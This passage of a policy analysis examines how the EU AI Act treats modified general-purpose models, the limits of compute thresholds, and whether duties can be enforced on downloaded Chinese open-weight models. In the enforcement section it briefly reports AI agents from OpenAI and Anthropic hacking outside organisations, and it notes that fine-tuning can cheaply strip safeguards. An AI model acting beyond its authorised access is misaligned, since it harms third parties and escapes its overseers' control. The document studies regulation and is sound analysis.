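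Composer 2 may also have systemic risk even if Kimi K2.5 does not. The compute counted toward the 10^25 threshold includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds on. By Robinson's figure, Composer 2 took four times as much compute as its base, so it is over the threshold if the base took more than 2.5 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and a model that size reaches 2.5 × 10^24 after about 13 trillion training tokens, fewer than DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Composer 2 is therefore probably over the threshold, and Composer 2.5, at almost seven times the base, is very likely over it. Cursor could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that neither model is among the most advanced, but it would have to explain why it called Composer 2 "a frontier-level coding model".

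When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. The questions about fine-tuning will not arise for that model, and the only question is which of the two companies is its provider.

### What the new provider owes

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data used in that modification. Cursor would have to describe its own code data and training tasks, but not the text on which Moonshot trained Kimi. That would be more than it has disclosed, since *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

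A modifier outside the EU, such as Cursor, also needs an authorised representative, even if Moonshot were exempt from appointing one for Kimi.

The open-source exemption doesn't pass from the original model to the modified one. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own product. Cursor therefore cannot claim the exemption just because Kimi's weights are public. A modifier who publishes the new weights can claim the exemption if it meets the usual conditions.

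The burden is much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the new provider takes on all the extra duties. The Commission does not limit these duties to the modification, and probably couldn't, since a modifier can't usefully test its changes apart from the model they are in. More modifiers may end up in this position. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

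### Is compute the right measure?

The main objection to the one-third test is that a cheap change can make a model much more dangerous. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research showing that modifiers can weaken a model's safeguards at relatively low cost while keeping most of its capabilities. They also cite a review in which most techniques for enhancing a finished model raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A modifier could use any of these techniques and stay far below the one-third threshold.

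Even for capabilities, a third is a high bar. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. They used a published scaling law, a formula that relates compute to a model's prediction error, and found that 14.4% more compute cuts the error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from chance variation. They rounded this up to 15% and proposed that fine-tuning should count towards a compute threshold then in force in the United States once it reached that level. By the same formula, a third more compute cuts the error by about 4%. The Commission is looking for a significant change, and a detectable one may be trivial. But the comparison suggests that a modifier can measurably improve a model without becoming its provider.

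Pistillo and Villalobos also describe several ways to get more capability out of less training compute. They wrote about thresholds for whole models, but most of their points carry over to modifications:

- A developer can enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which they estimate saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The compute spent on such a modification understates how much the model has changed.
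- A developer can let the model do more computation each time it answers. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at this stage can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. None of it counts in the one-third test, because nobody is training anything.
- A developer can distil a new model from an old one, for which they suggest allowing savings of up to about ten times. Here the developer of the new model is its provider in the ordinary way if the model is general-purpose, so the loophole mostly concerns whether the model has systemic risk.

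They would add up all the fine-tuning, even if a developer does it in stages. The Commission has not said whether it would do the same under the one-third test. Suppose three unrelated firms modify a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it received. The final model has taken 2.2 times as much compute as the original, but no firm has crossed the threshold if each compares its own work with the version it started from.

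The Commission's best reply is that the compute figure is only indicative. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, so the Commission could treat someone who removed the safeguards from a very capable model as a provider, however little compute it took. But it has not given an example of such a case, and someone who used only 0.01% of the original model's training compute could reasonably object that they did not expect to be treated as a provider.

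Lowering the threshold would also create problems. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama alone on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. Very few of their developers could evaluate a model for systemic risk or pay someone else to do it. Williams and colleagues warn that small developers facing such costs might leave the market or ignore the rules. They also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, though they note that causation is hard to prove.

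Williams and colleagues weigh three approaches. Regulators could put duties directly on modifiers, which would let them act against a dangerous modification but would cover a huge and varied group of people. They could instead require original developers to guard against modifications. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but many of the tools for it, such as monitoring customers and cutting off access, are impractical once weights are public. Or they could rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law, which is the lightest option and may not prevent much. Williams and colleagues favour starting with guidance and duties on original developers, then adding direct duties on some modifiers if harms from modified models mount up.

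Their sketch of those direct duties would cover people who modify a regulated model and either knowingly alter its safeguards in a significant way or have other reason to believe they have created an unacceptable risk. Heavy use of compute would be one of several warning signs. These modifiers would have to register and show that they had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or had dealt with it. This approach looks better suited to dangerous modifications than the Commission's test, under which someone who modifies a model with systemic risk owes either all the duties or none. But it is vaguer, and somebody who removes safeguards to cause harm is unlikely to register.

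Compute is a reasonable measure for the duties that apply to ordinary models. Those duties mostly concern documentation and training data, and a modifier who used little compute usually has little new data to report. The objection is much stronger for models with systemic risk, where the duties are meant to prevent harm.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification too small to create a new provider. For models with systemic risk, the Commission puts duties on those who make large modifications because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how these will affect the risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee smaller, ordinary modifications. A developer of such an open-weight model would then have to test before release how the model behaves after common kinds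 of fine-tuning, including fine-tuning that weakens its safeguards. Providers of models without systemic risk owe no risk assessment under these rules, so the original developer has no similar duty to extend to modified versions.

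## Whether the duties can be enforced once weights have been downloaded

The European Commission can act against a foreign developer that breaks the AI Act, but it cannot get back copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Its powers over general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2026, all apply to the provider. It can ask the provider for information, test the model, order changes, have the model taken off the market and impose fines. Some of these steps work without the developer's cooperation, while the rest depend on whether the developer has anything in the EU to lose.

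### Asking for information

The Commission normally begins enforcement with a written request. The AI Office sent its first ones, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law. It had also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security, including how they stop people or AI from stealing the model, a question that has little relevance to a developer that publishes its weights.

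If a company doesn't reply to a request, the Commission can send another, and can fine the company if it ignores that too. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a company for false, incomplete or misleading answers. This makes requests more useful against a developer outside the EU than they may seem, because a failure to reply is easy to prove, while proving that a copyright policy is inadequate could take years. But the request has to reach someone, and a developer with the open-source exemption doesn't need a representative in the EU to receive it.

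No Chinese developer is publicly known to have received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, would not tell Euractiv who had received one, but said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Cornelißen adds that the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Several Chinese developers probably fit that description, so it would be surprising if none had received one.

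### Testing the model

If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or have someone else do it, and it can demand access from the provider. It needs the provider's cooperation to evaluate a closed model but can download an open-weight one like anyone else, so this is the one step that publishing the weights makes easier.

Two EU bodies are already running such tests, according to *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, is studying others alongside American and European systems. It runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access or licences. Its study covers the models' capabilities, limitations and risks.

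Neither body has linked its tests to enforcement, and a Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the Joint Research Centre's work. Still, if the Joint Research Centre found that a Chinese model matched the best American ones, the AI Office would have evidence for designating that model as one with systemic risk, even without information from the developer.

Testing helps much less with the duties that an exempt developer owes. Running a model is not a reliable way to find out which websites its developer copied or whether the developer respected opt-outs. An outsider also cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the developer trained on, which they need to know to estimate the training compute.

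The AI Office also has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 staff. The New York Times later counted about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Much of their attention has gone to investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations this year. The investigation concerns closed models, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described it as the first test of the rules.

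### Mitigation, withdrawal and recall

The Commission usually holds what the Act calls a structured dialogue with a provider before ordering it to do anything. According to Cornelißen, the provider can offer commitments during the dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. If the dialogue fails, the Commission can order the provider to meet its duties, reduce the model's risks, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.

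Ordering a provider to meet the documentation duties still makes sense after a million downloads. A summary of the training content is as useful to a rights holder a year after release as on the first day, and one summary covers every copy.

An order to reduce risks achieves much less. The developer can train and publish a safer version, but people who want the original can keep it. They can also remove the new version's safeguards. In a joint report of November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China estimated that removing the safeguards from the newest open-weight model by Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) would cost a few thousand dollars of compute.

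A developer could withdraw its model by deleting the files from Hugging Face and no longer offering the model to European customers. But if it used the MIT licence, everyone who has the weights may still pass them on, and the licence has no clause that lets the developer revoke that permission.

Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen. The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as getting one returned, taken out of service or disabled. OpenAI could recall a model by switching it off for European customers, but the developer of a downloaded model doesn't know who has the copies and can't disable them. It could publish a notice asking people to delete the files, and careful companies might do so.

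### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

A Commission fine is hard to collect from a Chinese lab with no office, bank account or customers in the EU. Courts in EU countries can enforce the fine against assets there, but such a lab has nothing for them to seize, and a Chinese court is unlikely to help. A company that does business in Europe is much more exposed, even if the model itself was free. Alibaba, which releases Qwen's weights, also runs a cloud business. Siemens has expanded its partnership with Alibaba Cloud and built Qwen into its software for managing industrial products, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). Alibaba therefore has contracts to protect and good reason to respond to the Commission.

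### What Chinese developers have done so far

Chinese developers have begun to publish training summaries, and this is among the few duties that outsiders can check. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin (AIAL) searches for the summaries and grades them. On 7 August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, including those for DeepSeek-V4, Tencent's Hy3 and four ByteDance models.

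The Commission's requests may have prompted some of these. The timing fits, but the start of enforcement alone could have had the same effect. AIAL also found summaries very hard to locate, so it may have missed some that were already online in August.

Quality is poor, and not only among Chinese developers. AIAL gave DeepSeek-V4 a D+ for both transparency and usefulness, close to the bottom of its table. Tencent's Hy3 got a C+ and a C, slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got a C+ and a D+.

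The list contains no summary from Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai. AIAL separately lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but don't, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. The three Chinese companies are missing from this second list too, so 46 is probably too low.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, so DeepSeek can't yet be in breach for having none for V3. AIAL left these models out of its August count of missing summaries. The later deadline doesn't apply to new models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

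None of the large Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai, has signed the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and neither has Meta. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. A company may lawfully decline to sign, but it then has to show compliance some other way.

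Chinese model developers also stayed out of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations had signed by early August. Huxiu suggests that they may face competing pressures from two governments, since promoting their open weights in Europe could hasten Chinese limits on exporting them. That is a guess about their motives, and they may just see little benefit in signing.

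It is unclear whether any Chinese developer has appointed an authorised representative. The Act doesn't require a public register of representatives, and Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, doesn't name the firm's clients.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety test results for only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). These figures don't measure compliance, because the Act doesn't require safety evaluations for most models, many of these models came out before the duties applied, and the companies may have run tests without publishing them. But only nine of the 857 had a result at or before launch, when a test is most useful for an open-weight model.

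### Can't be enforced, or shouldn't exist?

The House committees provide some of the best evidence for doubting that anyone can enforce rules on downloaded weights. Over seven months they questioned companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. The committees contrast these models with Huawei's network equipment, which was expensive to remove but possible to find.

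The committees have a reason to stress the danger, because they want the United States to rely less on Chinese models, but Cursor's history supports them on traceability. The company did not acknowledge that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi until outsiders spotted the connection. If a company can hide the base model of a prominent product from its customers, the AI Office has little chance of finding the same weights in the internal software of a firm in Lyon.

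Other critics would object to the duties even if every developer obeyed them. TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign the code of practice because it found the code too restrictive and thought it set Europe "down the wrong path". In 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, Open Future and others asked lawmakers to make clear that developing open-source AI components together and sharing them in public repositories would not trigger the Act's requirements. The open-source exemption gave them part of what they wanted.

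The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that defences belong mainly where attacks happen, such as in email filters, because harm depends on context that the model doesn't have. A model asked to write a marketing email, for example, has no information about whether the sender will attach malware to it. On this view, a duty on the developer is misdirected even when it is enforceable. The argument works well for phishing, but it is weaker where the model supplies a skill that the attacker lacks and the defender can't patch everything in time.

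The objection that the cost falls on small developers looks weak for the training summary. AIAL's best grades went to Pleias, a small French company, and to public or community projects such as Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative. Bielik, a Polish community model, got a B+ for transparency, higher than anything from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Developers who trained on open data and have nothing to hide can write a summary more easily. Evaluating systemic risk costs far more, but few small groups will ever train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

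### The case for duties before release

Many safety researchers think regulation should apply earlier because nobody can recall downloaded weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues that some models will be too risky to open-source, at least at first, and that developers should assess the risks before deciding. The Act partly follows this approach, since the developer of a very large model may have to notify the Commission months before release.

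The safety chapter of the code of practice also covers open release. It requires signatories to choose safeguards that suit how they distribute the model and that withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. Its examples include not making the weights downloadable at first. The duty to protect the weights against theft ends once the developer has published them. These rules are sensible for open-weight models, but the Chinese companies that release the most capable ones haven't signed the code.

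In November 2026 three advocacy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with the support of researchers including Stuart Russell. They asked the Commission to follow up its information requests with all its powers, up to removing models from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They did not single out open-weight models, against which market removal is the weakest of these powers. They also asked for the EU to be able to check what providers declare about compute and evaluation results, which is better suited to open-weight developers. A foreign developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP avoids all the systemic-risk duties, and at present the Commission would struggle to prove the figure wrong.

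None of this works against a developer determined to ignore the EU. It can train the model in China, skip the notification and publish the weights before the AI Office knows the model exists. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung warn that small developers might ignore the rules, and the same is true of a large developer with no European income.

The Chinese government may have more influence over such a developer than the EU does. The House committees noted reports that China has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, European companies would lose access to new releases for reasons unrelated to the AI Act, but would still have the old ones.

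### Who is still within reach

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and around the same time its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. In May, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to either make its transfers of users' data to China lawful, stop them, or remove its apps from the German stores. DeepSeek did not comply, and in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. Anyone in Italy or Germany could still download DeepSeek's weights throughout this period.

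The Commission could try something similar with Hugging Face. The Digital Services Act defines illegal content broadly enough to include information connected with the unlawful sale or supply of a product. If the Commission had ordered a model off the EU market, a notice would probably give Hugging Face knowledge of illegal content, and it would risk liability if it left the files up. No court has decided whether this works for model weights. If it did, most users would lose their usual source, although copies would remain on other sites and on private machines.

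Cloud firms are easier to find, because they advertise. The Commission can order only providers to withdraw a model, so it can't tell a cloud firm in Frankfurt to stop running DeepSeek's weights. But the firm sells to banks and manufacturers whose lawyers would hear about a formal recall, and few of these customers would want to keep using a recalled model.

Business customers are probably the most useful point of control. National authorities can order a dangerous AI product off the market whatever model it uses, and the company that sells it in the EU has an address and assets there. Customers can also ask the developer for documents that the Commission can't easily get. A German manufacturer building Qwen into its products can require a training summary and test results as a condition of the contract, and Alibaba has a commercial reason to supply them. The AI Office has opened a reporting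 channel for firms that build on other companies' models, though a firm that depends on a free model has little incentive to report its developer.

This supports the critics who would rather regulate uses, but only for users who have something to lose. The House committees cite reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks this autumn used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Such an attacker has no contract with Alibaba and no reason to delete the weights after a recall. The attack might have been harder if the developer had chosen to test the model and add safeguards before releasing it.
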